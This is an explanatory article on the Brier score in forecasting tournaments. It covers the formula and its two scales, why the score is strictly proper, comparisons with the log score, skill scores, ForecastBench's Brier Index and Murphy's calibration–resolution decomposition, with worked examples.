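# The Brier score in forecasting tournaments: what it measures, how daily averaging works and what behaviour it rewards

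## The Brier score and how to read one

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability forecast was. It is the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950, using rain forecasts as his example. Medical researchers now use it to test models of disease risk, and it is the usual measure of accuracy in tournaments where people and AI systems put probabilities on elections, wars and prices. Formulas like this, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a number, are called *scoring rules*.

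Much of the evidence on how the score works in practice comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a geopolitical forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored it in the 2010s. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a four-year contest with hundreds of questions, on which competitors had to submit updated probabilities every day. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, was a group of academics who recruited volunteers to forecast. Campbell (2015), a volunteer in the project's fourth season, traces the tournament to a series of events that had surprised the intelligence agencies. The project's commercial successor, Good Judgment, runs Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast.

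Metaculus, another public forecasting platform, bases all its own scores on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, according to LessWrong's *Scoring Rules*. It also reports Brier scores for its track record. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a benchmark for AI forecasters that draws its questions from prediction markets and public databases. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people selected for exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

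### The formula

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The list of outcomes has to cover every case without overlap, so that exactly one of them happens. Write $f_j$ for the probability on outcome $j$, and let $o_j$ be 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for all the others. With $K$ possible outcomes, the Brier score of the forecast is

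$$BS = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (f_j - o_j)^2 .$$

The score for a set of questions is the mean of the scores on each.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, takes an example from the football tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs, where everyone submits probabilities for win, draw and loss. Suppose an entrant gives Brazil a 50% chance of beating Ghana, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, and Brazil wins. The squared errors are $(0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$, $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and $0.2^2 = 0.04$, which add up to a score of 0.38. An entrant who knows nothing about football and gives each result one third scores 0.67.

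A third entrant, who says 55%, 45% and 0%, gives a higher probability to what happened but scores 0.405, slightly worse than 0.38. This entrant put all the remaining probability on the draw, and squaring penalises one large error more than two smaller ones with the same total. MacKay finds it rather unfair that the probabilities of things that did not happen should count. On yes/no questions, a higher probability on what happened always gives a better score, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no".

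### Two scales under one name

All the scores in the football example are on the *full scale*, which runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster gets the worst score, 2, by being certain of an outcome that does not happen. The squared error is 1 for that outcome and 1 for the outcome that occurred.

On a yes/no question the two squared errors are always equal, since a forecast that is 0.2 too low on "yes" is 0.2 too high on "no". Many authors therefore count only one of them, which gives the *half scale*, from 0 to 1. On this scale the Brier score is the mean squared error of the probability of "yes". The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of snow at 75% on one day and 92% on the next. It snows on both days, so the average score is 0.03445 on the half scale and 0.0689 on the full scale.

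| Forecast on a yes/no question | Half scale | Full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, and right | 0 | 0 |
| 80% on what happened | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% on what did not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Certain, and wrong | 1 | 2 |

An 80% forecast scores sixteen times as high when it is wrong as when it is right. A forecaster who says 80% on many questions, and is right on exactly 80% of them, averages 0.16 on the half scale or 0.32 on the full scale. Nobody could improve on that without knowing more about the individual questions. The 50% row is a benchmark only for questions with two outcomes. Equal probabilities on $K$ outcomes score $1 - 1/K$ on the full scale, or 0.75 with four outcomes.

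Published scores often don't state their scale, and software defaults differ. By default, scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*, a function in a popular Python library, gives half-scale scores for two outcomes and full-scale scores for three or more. The mclust package for the R language halves scores by default even with more than two outcomes, so the same football forecasts would score half as much in R as in Python. Some authors also flip the sign so that higher is better, a rarer convention that Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, advises readers to watch for. MacKay both flips and halves, and prints the 0.38 above as −0.19, but one number in his article is full-scale. He gives the score to beat as −0.5 where it rains on half of all days, which is full-scale, and −0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, which is half-scale. Ignoring the sign, the half-scale figures are 0.25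 and 0.09, and the full-scale ones are 0.50 and 0.18.

The same mistake is possible when comparing tournaments. Merkle and Hartman report that four forecasting systems in ACE scored between 0.320 and 0.353, on the full scale. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives ForecastBench scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the half scale. The best ACE score is about four times the superforecasters' score as published, but only about twice that score when halved to 0.160 to put both on the same scale. The remaining gap can't be read as a difference in skill, because the questions were different.

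According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, ForecastBench moved to a third scale in March 2026, a "Brier Index" on which perfect forecasts score 100% and always guessing 50% scores 50%. Epoch AI adds that 0% is maximally wrong and that the index adjusts for difficulty. The conversion cannot be a straight line, because that would put a half-scale score of 0.25 at 75% instead of 50%. One minus the square root of the half-scale score fits all three points. On a curved scale like that, equal gaps in the index do not correspond to equal gaps in the Brier score.

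### Brier's ten forecasts

Meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*. He worried that a forecaster whose best guess was not the forecast with the best expected score had to either ignore the grading scheme or let it influence the forecast, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He thought this was tempting because working out how a forecast will affect one's score is often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He doubted that one could exist in general, but thought it could for forecasts stated as probabilities, since an honest probability has the best expected result under his score.

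Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts of the probability of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the full scale (0.095 on the half scale). For comparison, he imagined a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and gave the same probability every time. The best constant forecast is the base rate, the share of occasions on which it rained. Here that is 30%, which scores $1 - (0.3^2 + 0.7^2) = 0.42$ on the full scale. The actual forecaster did much better, and so must have had some ability to tell wet occasions from dry ones, although ten forecasts are very few to judge by.

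No one knows the base rate of the coming days. A forecaster without skill would have to estimate it from climate records. If that estimate had been 20%, forecasting 20% every day would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is the reward for predicting that the period as a whole would be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days would be wet.

Forecasting "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would have been right seven times. Each of the three misses scores the maximum of 2, so the average would have been 0.60 on the full scale. Brier expected forecasters to learn quickly that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". By then the Weather Bureau had tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some forecasters had objected to it. Brier attributed most of the criticism to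 misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

### Why a score needs its questions

The 0.42 in Brier's example depends on how often it rained on those ten occasions. Had it rained once instead of three times, the best constant forecast would have scored 0.18 without any more skill. Hoessly (2025) shows how misleading this can be in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, which uses the half scale throughout. If an event has a true probability $q$, a forecaster who states $q$ has an expected score of $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for a one-in-ten risk, and no forecaster can expect to do better without information that changes $q$.

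Hoessly simulated patients from two risk models based on a US health survey, one for smoking (26.3% of people) and one for osteoporosis (7%). Forecasts that exactly matched each person's risk of being a smoker had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were ten percentage points too high had a median of 0.064. The flawed forecasts scored far better than the perfect ones because most people's risk of osteoporosis is close to zero. The choice of questions can affect the score more than errors in the forecasts do. Under the formula, misstating a probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score. Even with perfect forecasts, the expected score is 0.07 higher for events with a true probability of 20% than for events with a true probability of 10%.

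Even when base rates match, flawed forecasts for one set of events can score better than perfect forecasts for another. In two other simulations, the event happened about half the time. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 where most true probabilities were near the middle, while forecasts with errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 where the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Scores also vary by chance. With 300 cases, the perfect smoking forecasts scored between 0.145 and 0.191 in 95% of the runs.

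MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments that asked about different events. A gap in raw scores is informative when the forecasters answered the same questions, and enough of them. Forecasters in open tournaments choose which questions to answer, so organisers either compare each forecaster with the crowd on those questions or estimate how hard each question was.

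### Outcomes that come in order

Some questions divide a quantity into ranges. For example, a question might ask whether the price of oil at the end of the year will be below $60, between $60 and $80, or above $80. One forecaster gives these ranges 10%, 70% and 20%, and another gives them 70%, 10% and 20%. If the price ends above $80, both score 1.14 on the full scale, because the ordinary formula ignores that the middle range is closer to the outcome than the lowest.

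The ordered version of the score works with cumulative probabilities. Each boundary between ranges becomes a yes/no question: will the price end below $60, and will it end below $80? Merkle and Hartman give the formula for ACE as the average of the squared errors at the boundaries,

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}(F_j - O_j)^2 ,$$

where $F_j$ is the probability on range $j$ and everything below it, and $O_j$ is 1 if the outcome fell there and 0 if not. With two outcomes this is the ordinary half-scale score. The first forecaster has cumulative probabilities of 10% and 80%, the second 70% and 80%, and the right answer at both boundaries is 0. Their scores are $(0.01 + 0.64)/2 = 0.325$ and $(0.49 + 0.64)/2 = 0.565$ on the half scale, or 0.65 and 1.13 on the full scale. The near miss now beats the far miss.

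Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, constructed families of scoring rules that give credit for near misses, by taking account of the order of the outcomes, and still make a forecaster's true belief the best report. Wheatcroft (2021), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that this credit adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring. In two simulation experiments on football forecasts, a form of the log score outperformed both the ordinary Brier score and the ordered one. The experiments cover only football, where a draw is only loosely between a win and a loss, but the argument would apply to oil prices too.

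In the ACE data that Merkle and Hartman analysed, 21% of the 76 questions had ordered outcomes. Such questions lower the average score. A forecast that gives equal probabilities to three unordered outcomes always scores 0.67 on the full scale. With three ordered outcomes, the same forecast scores 0.22 if the middle one occurs and 0.56 if either of the others does.

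## What can be proved about a single forecast

Brier's claim that an honest probability has the best expected result takes one line of algebra to prove. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $f$. On the half scale the score will be $(1-f)^2$ if the event happens and $f^2$ if it doesn't. Weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks it is gives an expected score of

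$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p - 2pf + f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2 .$$

The term $p(1-p)$ depends only on the forecaster's belief, so the report can't change it. The other term, $(f-p)^2$, is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. The Brier score is also *strictly proper*, meaning that every other report has a worse expected score.

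The formula also gives the exact expected penalty for misreporting, which is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.22 from reporting 80% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. The penalty for a given difference is the same in either direction and at every level of belief. Rounding every probability to the nearest ten points adds at most 0.0025 per question to the expected score, so the score does little to encourage fine distinctions.

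If $p$ stands for the event's true probability instead of the forecaster's belief, the same algebra gives the expected long-run score. On the same event, a sincere forecaster whose belief is ten points off has the same expected score as a well-informed one who deliberately reports a probability ten points off, so the score alone can't be used to tell error from dishonesty.

With more than two outcomes, the argument applies to each outcome separately. On the full scale the expected score is

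$$\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{j}(f_j - p_j)^2 .$$

An entrant in the York football tournament who believes the three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.62 if they report those probabilities. Submitting 55%, 45% and 0% instead would raise the expected score by $0.05^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.065$. The version for ordered outcomes is also strictly proper, because it averages yes/no scores at the boundaries between outcomes, and an honest report gives the best expected score at each boundary.

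### What goes wrong with absolute error

Squaring is essential to the proof. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the expected penalty would be $p(1-f) + (1-p)f = p + f(1-2p)$, which is a straight line in $f$ and so has its lowest point at one end. A forecaster would minimise the expected penalty by reporting 100% for any event they believed more likely than not, and 0% for any they believed less likely. Someone who believed the probability was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 if they reported 70% and 0.30 if they reported 100%.

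Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a fair die and a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, with higher scores being better. A forecaster who gives a six its true chance of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

### Tangents to a curve

Infinitely many scoring rules besides Brier's are strictly proper, and a graph shows how to construct them. On the half scale, an honest forecaster with belief $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$. Plotted against $p$, this is a dome that rises from zero at either end to 0.25 in the middle. If the report $f$ is instead fixed at 70%, the expected score is a straight line, from 0.49 where the event is impossible to 0.09 where it is certain. The line touches the dome at $p = 70\%$ and lies above it everywhere else, by $(f-p)^2$.

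The construction also works in reverse. Any curve that bends downwards all the way along gives a proper rule if the two scores for each report $f$ are read off the ends of the tangent at $f$. Since the tangent never dips below the curve, no report can have a better expected score than the honest one. John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 described proper scoring rules in this way. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that, under a mild technical condition, every proper rule comes from such a curve. Their theorem covers forecasts of continuous quantities as well as lists of outcomes. In their convention higher scores are better, so the curve bends upwards and the theorem is about convex functions.

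If part of the curve is straight, all reports along that part share a tangent and get the same scores, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. One example is accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the same accuracy score by reporting 51%, 70% or 100%.

### The Brier score as a bundle of decisions

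Another way to understand the score is to look at how people use forecasts. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for \$10,000, and a flood without them would do \$100,000 of damage. The barriers are worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm wastes \$10,000 and a missed flood costs an extra \$90,000. More generally, if the threshold for acting is a probability of $c$, a false alarm costs a fraction $c$ of the damage and a miss costs a fraction $1-c$.

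The town only needs to know which side of 10% the forecast is on. Other users have other costs and so other thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this cost model to interpret the Brier score as an average over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the forecast is $f$ and no flood comes, everyone with a threshold below $f$ has acted for nothing. If a flood does come, everyone with a threshold above $f$ has failed to prepare. The average losses in the two cases are

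$$\int_0^f c\,dc = \frac{f^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_f^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-f)^2}{2} .$$

The half-scale Brier score is therefore twice the average loss. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two, which does not change any ranking.

This also explains why small errors do so little harm. A forecaster who believes 10% and reports 12% misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between the two, and for them the decision was close anyway. Doubling the error doubles both the number of people misled and the average harm to each, so the total harm quadruples.

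Critics object to weighting all thresholds equally. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, points out that this puts much weight on thresholds that don't matter in practice, especially for extreme events, where preparations are often worthwhile even at a small probability. Assel and colleagues argued similarly about medicine in 2017 that the average includes trade-offs no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a relevant range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 1% and 4% get the same score whatever happens.

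That is still more informative than a single threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) treats accuracy as the special case in which the only threshold is 50%, so that false alarms and misses count equally. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

An organiser who doesn't know what decisions the forecasts will inform has good reason to cover the whole range of thresholds, but no obvious reason to weight them all equally. The log score covers the same range but gives each threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

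### The case for the log score

The log score is also strictly proper. Here it is the penalty $-\ln f$, where $f$ is the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred, so lower is better, as with the Brier score. The two rules differ most on rare events. The table gives expected scores for four forecasts of an event whose true probability is 1%.

| Forecast | Brier score, half scale | Log penalty |
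|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.0701 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |
| 3% | 0.01030 | 0.0652 |

If an event has a 1% probability, a forecast of zero has an expected Brier score only 1% worse than a forecast of 1%, and better than a forecast of 3%. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) note that for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. Their example is a probability of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. At that probability, a model that ruled out an earthquake would have a better expected Brier score than one that gave it a 0.3% chance. They suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems better,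 because overconfidence in those systems can lead to deaths.

The small differences in the Brier column matter because tournaments average rare events together with everything else. Suppose 100 questions each have a 1% chance of resolving "yes", and exactly one does. A forecaster who said 1% every time beats one who said 0.1% every time by a total of 0.0081 on the half scale. If both also forecast a coin toss, and the overconfident forecaster happens to say 60% for the right side while the other says 50%, the overconfident forecaster wins that question by 0.09, eleven times the other's lead on the hundred rare events. Under the log score, the lead on the rare events is 1.41 and the lead on the coin toss is only 0.18.

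The log score also depends only on the probability given to what happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a 1966 proof that no other proper rule has this property when there are more than two outcomes. The log score therefore avoids MacKay's complaint about the football tournament, where an entrant could give Brazil's win a higher probability than a rival did and still get a worse score. Bickel expects students to find such a result unfair in an exam. The same property means that the log score gives no credit for near misses on questions with ordered outcomes.

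If a forecaster takes earlier results into account when giving each probability, their log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals is then the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, which measures how far the results should shift an observer's confidence from one forecaster to the other. Someone choosing which forecaster to trust needs this quantity, and the Brier score doesn't provide it.

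### The case for the Brier score

Under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0% for something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. The Brier score is bounded, so it penalises extreme errors less severely, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes. This is useful in a tournament, where people make typing errors and organisers sometimes resolve questions in ways that nobody expected.

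Even without forecasts of zero, a few events can decide a ranking under the log score. In the example of 100 questions with a 1% chance each, there is a 37% chance that none resolves "yes". The forecaster who said 0.1% then wins on those questions under both rules. This undeserved lead is only 0.0099 under the Brier score, but 0.90 under the log score, about five times the value of the lucky coin toss. Serafini and colleagues report that seismologists also worry that a few observations can have too much influence on likelihood-based comparisons.

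In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten gave a more principled defence by deriving the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score up to scaling, from a set of axioms. The axiom that excludes the log score is *neutrality*. If two theories give an event different probabilities and one of them is right, the expected loss from using the wrong theory should be the same whichever one it is. For probabilities of 1% and 10%, the Brier score gives a loss of 0.0081 either way. The log score gives a loss of 0.071 for reporting 10% when the truth is 1%, and 0.144 for reporting 1% when the truth is 10%. Savage had already shown that only the quadratic rule has this symmetry on yes/no questions.

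Whether symmetry is desirable depends on what the forecasts are for. A government that treats a 10% risk of war as 1% has probably made a worse mistake than one that treats a 1% risk as 10%. A defender of the Brier score can object that this judgement about consequences has no place in a measure of accuracy, but an even spread of thresholds is also a choice about which decisions count.

The choice between the Brier score and the log score often makes little difference to rankings. On a single yes/no question, the two rules always put forecasters in the same order. Bickel favours the log score, partly because risk aversion usually distorts it least, but found that the two rules ranked students similarly on a Stanford exam. The students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rank correlation between the two rules was 0.991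 for the whole exam and never below 0.906 on a single question. Agreement was weaker in a 1970 experiment in which 72 people forecast share prices in five categories, with correlations between 0.768 and 0.938 over ten sessions.

Metaculus, which uses the log score, avoids infinite penalties by limiting forecasts on yes/no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.01% also has to report 0.1%, which is ten times as high.

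### Skill scores

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant, leaves the best report where it was. The half scale and the full scale therefore reward the same behaviour. Other transformations can break propriety, and one of the most common is the *skill score*, which compares a forecaster with a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{ref}}} .$$

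Perfect forecasts score 1 and the reference scores 0. If the reference is a base rate from earlier records, $BS_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number and the skill score stays proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson write in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that, in practice, people usually take the base rate from the sample they are scoring. The outcomes then affect the denominator as well as the forecaster's errors.

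Suppose a forecaster faces four questions and already knows the answers to three of them: one "yes" and two "no". The fourth is a coin toss. If it comes out "no", the base rate is one in four and the reference score is 0.1875 on the half scale. If it comes out "yes", the base rate is one half and the reference score is 0.25. Dividing by the larger reference score makes the penalty for an error smaller when the answer is "yes", so the best forecast to report is 43%, even though the probability of "yes" is 50%.

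With 400 questions in similar proportions, one more "yes" hardly moves the base rate, and the best report is 49.8%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the incentive to misreport becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery accept this but reject a later claim that the skill score is proper in general.

Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score cannot be *equitable*, meaning that all constant forecasts get the same expected score. If an event happens 30% of the time, a strictly proper score must rate always saying 30% better on average than always saying 50%, though neither takes any skill at telling one case from another. Readers therefore need to know the reference forecast to interpret a skill score of zero.

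### The Brier Index

The Brier Index that ForecastBench adopted in 2026 is another transformation. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{BS}\right) \times 100\%,$$

with $BS$ the average half-scale score, after an adjustment for question difficulty. Their aim was to get rid of squared units, which are hard to explain to anyone outside the field. A score of 0.086, the superforecasters' at the time, becomes 70.6%. That is what someone would get by saying 70.6% for everything that happened and 29.4% for everything that didn't.

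The index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues state in their post that it is, because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score, meaning that a better Brier score always gives a better index. But suppose a forecaster believes 70% on a single question. An honest report earns an index of 70 if the event happens and 30 if not, for an expected $0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 30 = 58$. Reporting 100% earns 100 or 0, for a higher expected index of 70. On one question the square root undoes the squaring, so the index depends only on absolute error. A footnote in the same post shows that absolute error is improper, and a reader raised this objection to the index in the comments.

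A monotonic transformation preserves the order of scores after the event, but it may not preserve propriety, which depends on the average score expected before the event. The average of a square root is generally not the square root of the average. The index's curvature makes a gamble between a very good and a very bad Brier score more attractive than on the original scale.

ForecastBench applies the square root only once, to the average over all of a forecaster's questions. With many independent questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the average becomes predictable and a forecaster gains little by gambling on extreme reports. A forecaster who believes 70% on each of three independent questions still has a higher expected score from reporting 100% on all of them (56.4) than from reporting 70% (55.7). With four questions, reporting 70% is better, by 55.3 to 53.4. The best report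 is still slightly too extreme, by roughly 2 percentage points with ten such questions and 0.2 with a hundred. The problem is negligible on a benchmark with hundreds of questions, unless many of them depend on the same event, such as an election, and so behave more like a single question.

The index preserves the leaderboard rankings but changes the gaps between forecasters. An improvement in the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 adds 1.1 points to the index, and one from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. Steady improvement in the Brier score therefore speeds up on the index. A straight line fitted to the index leaves out this acceleration, so it reaches any given level later. When Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the same results on both scales, the projected date at which AI systems would match superforecasters was March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index.

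They call the shift an artefact of the method and say they have no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other. The two-month shift is also small compared with the projections' 95% intervals, which each spanned about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had earlier used the plain Brier score to project parity in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity, which was earlier than all three central estimates but within all three intervals.

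## How the score divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or by stating probabilities that are too high or too low. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to measure these two faults separately in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His formula has three terms. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the event occurred. *Resolution* measures how far the forecasts separated cases in which the event was common from cases in which it was rare. *Miscalibration* measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies. Meteorologists call this last term reliability, although a higher value means less reliable forecasts.

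### Sorting the cases by forecast

Suppose a forecaster answers twenty yes/no questions. They forecast 80% on ten of them, and the event happens in seven. They forecast 20% on the other ten, and the event happens in one. On the half scale, each forecast scores 0.04 if it was on the right side of 50% and 0.64 if it was on the wrong side. Sixteen were right and four were wrong, so the scores add up to 3.2 and the average is 0.16.

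To derive Murphy's formula, sort the cases into groups that received the same forecast. Write $f_k$ for the forecast in group $k$, $w_k$ for the group's share of all cases, and $\bar o_k$ for the share of the group in which the event happened. Within the group, a fraction $\bar o_k$ of the forecasts score $(1-f_k)^2$ and the rest score $f_k^2$, so the group's average is

$$\bar o_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-\bar o_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-\bar o_k)^2 + \bar o_k(1-\bar o_k) .$$

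This is the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over the groups gives

$$BS = \sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k) .$$

The first sum is the miscalibration. In the example, the forecasts are 80% and 20% and the frequencies are 70% and 10%, so both groups are off by 10 percentage points and the sum is 0.01. The second sum is the variance of the outcomes within each group, averaged over the groups, which here is $(0.21 + 0.09)/2 = 0.15$.

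The next step brings in the overall base rate $\bar o$, which is 8 in 20, or 40%. The total variance of the outcomes, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, is the variance within groups plus the variance between groups. Therefore

$$\sum_k w_k\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k) = \bar o(1-\bar o) - \sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2 .$$

Multiplying out the last sum confirms this, because the group frequencies average to $\bar o$. Substituting it into the previous equation gives Murphy's result:

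$$BS = \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} .$$

In the example the uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The two group frequencies are each 30 percentage points from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.09. The score is $0.24 - 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.16$, as before.

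A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each group against the forecast, and it shows two of the terms. Miscalibration is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, where forecast and frequency are equal. Resolution is their average squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate.

### Three forecasts of the same events

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter one that compares three sets of forecasts for the same events. The first set is the forecasts the forecaster issued. The second is the *recalibrated* forecasts, in which the observed frequency of each group replaces the original number, so 80% becomes 70% and 20% becomes 10%. The third gives the base rate of 40% every time. Their half-scale scores are 0.16, 0.15 and 0.24.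 Whatever the three scores are, it is always true that

$$B_{\text{issued}} = B_{\text{base}} - (B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{recal}}) + (B_{\text{issued}} - B_{\text{recal}}) ,$$

and Siegert proves that the three parts on the right are Murphy's three terms. Uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only the base rate. Resolution is the most that anyone could improve on that score by using the forecaster's sorting of the cases. Miscalibration is what the forecaster lost by putting the wrong numbers on the groups.

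The base rate is only one possible reference, and Siegert thinks it is often a poor one. Where rain is more common in winter, a forecaster who knows only the time of year has positive resolution under Murphy's formula. A reference that accounts for the seasons would lower uncertainty and resolution by the same amount and leave miscalibration unchanged.

### What recalibration can fix

Recalibrating the twenty forecasts removes the miscalibration of 0.01. It doesn't change the uncertainty, which depends only on the events. It also leaves the resolution at 0.09, because resolution is calculated from the group frequencies, not from the probabilities the forecaster gave each group. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. Zhu and Ebert, writing for meteorologists, conclude that statistical correction can in principle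 always fix reliability but can never improve resolution. To improve resolution, the forecaster would have to work out which three of the ten events at 80% were not going to happen.

Forecasters learn that 80% should have been 70% only after the outcomes are known, so a usable correction has to come from earlier forecasts. With only ten forecasts in a group, luck alone can easily produce a ten-point gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency.

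A clumsy correction can also lower resolution, by merging groups that should stay apart. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined seven AI models that sort pictures into ten classes. The method that did best in an earlier comparison of recalibration methods, based on calibration error alone, sorted each class's probabilities into bins and replaced them with the class's frequency in the bin. Averaged over the classes on the half scale, this method cut miscalibration from 0.0006 to 0.0001 but lowered resolution from 0.083 to 0.072. The Brier score more than doubled, from 0.008 to 0.018, and the share of pictures put in the wrong class rose from 4.9% to 11%.

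Something similar may hold for training people. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, discusses an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people feedback on their probabilities for general-knowledge questions. Calibration generally improved and resolution stayed about the same. Yates notes that the instructions apparently included little about resolution, but doubts that feedback alone could improve it, because people would need different information or a different way of using the information they have.

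### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster who says 40% on all twenty questions is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens 40% of the time. All the cases are in one group, so the resolution is zero and the score equals the uncertainty, 0.24. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who knows the base rate.

The table compares this forecaster with others on the same twenty questions.

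| Forecasts (half scale) | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, as issued | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The same, recalibrated to 70% and 10% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 40% every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A rival's 80%, 40% and 0% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| The issued forecasts with 80% and 20% swapped | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Certain and always right | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

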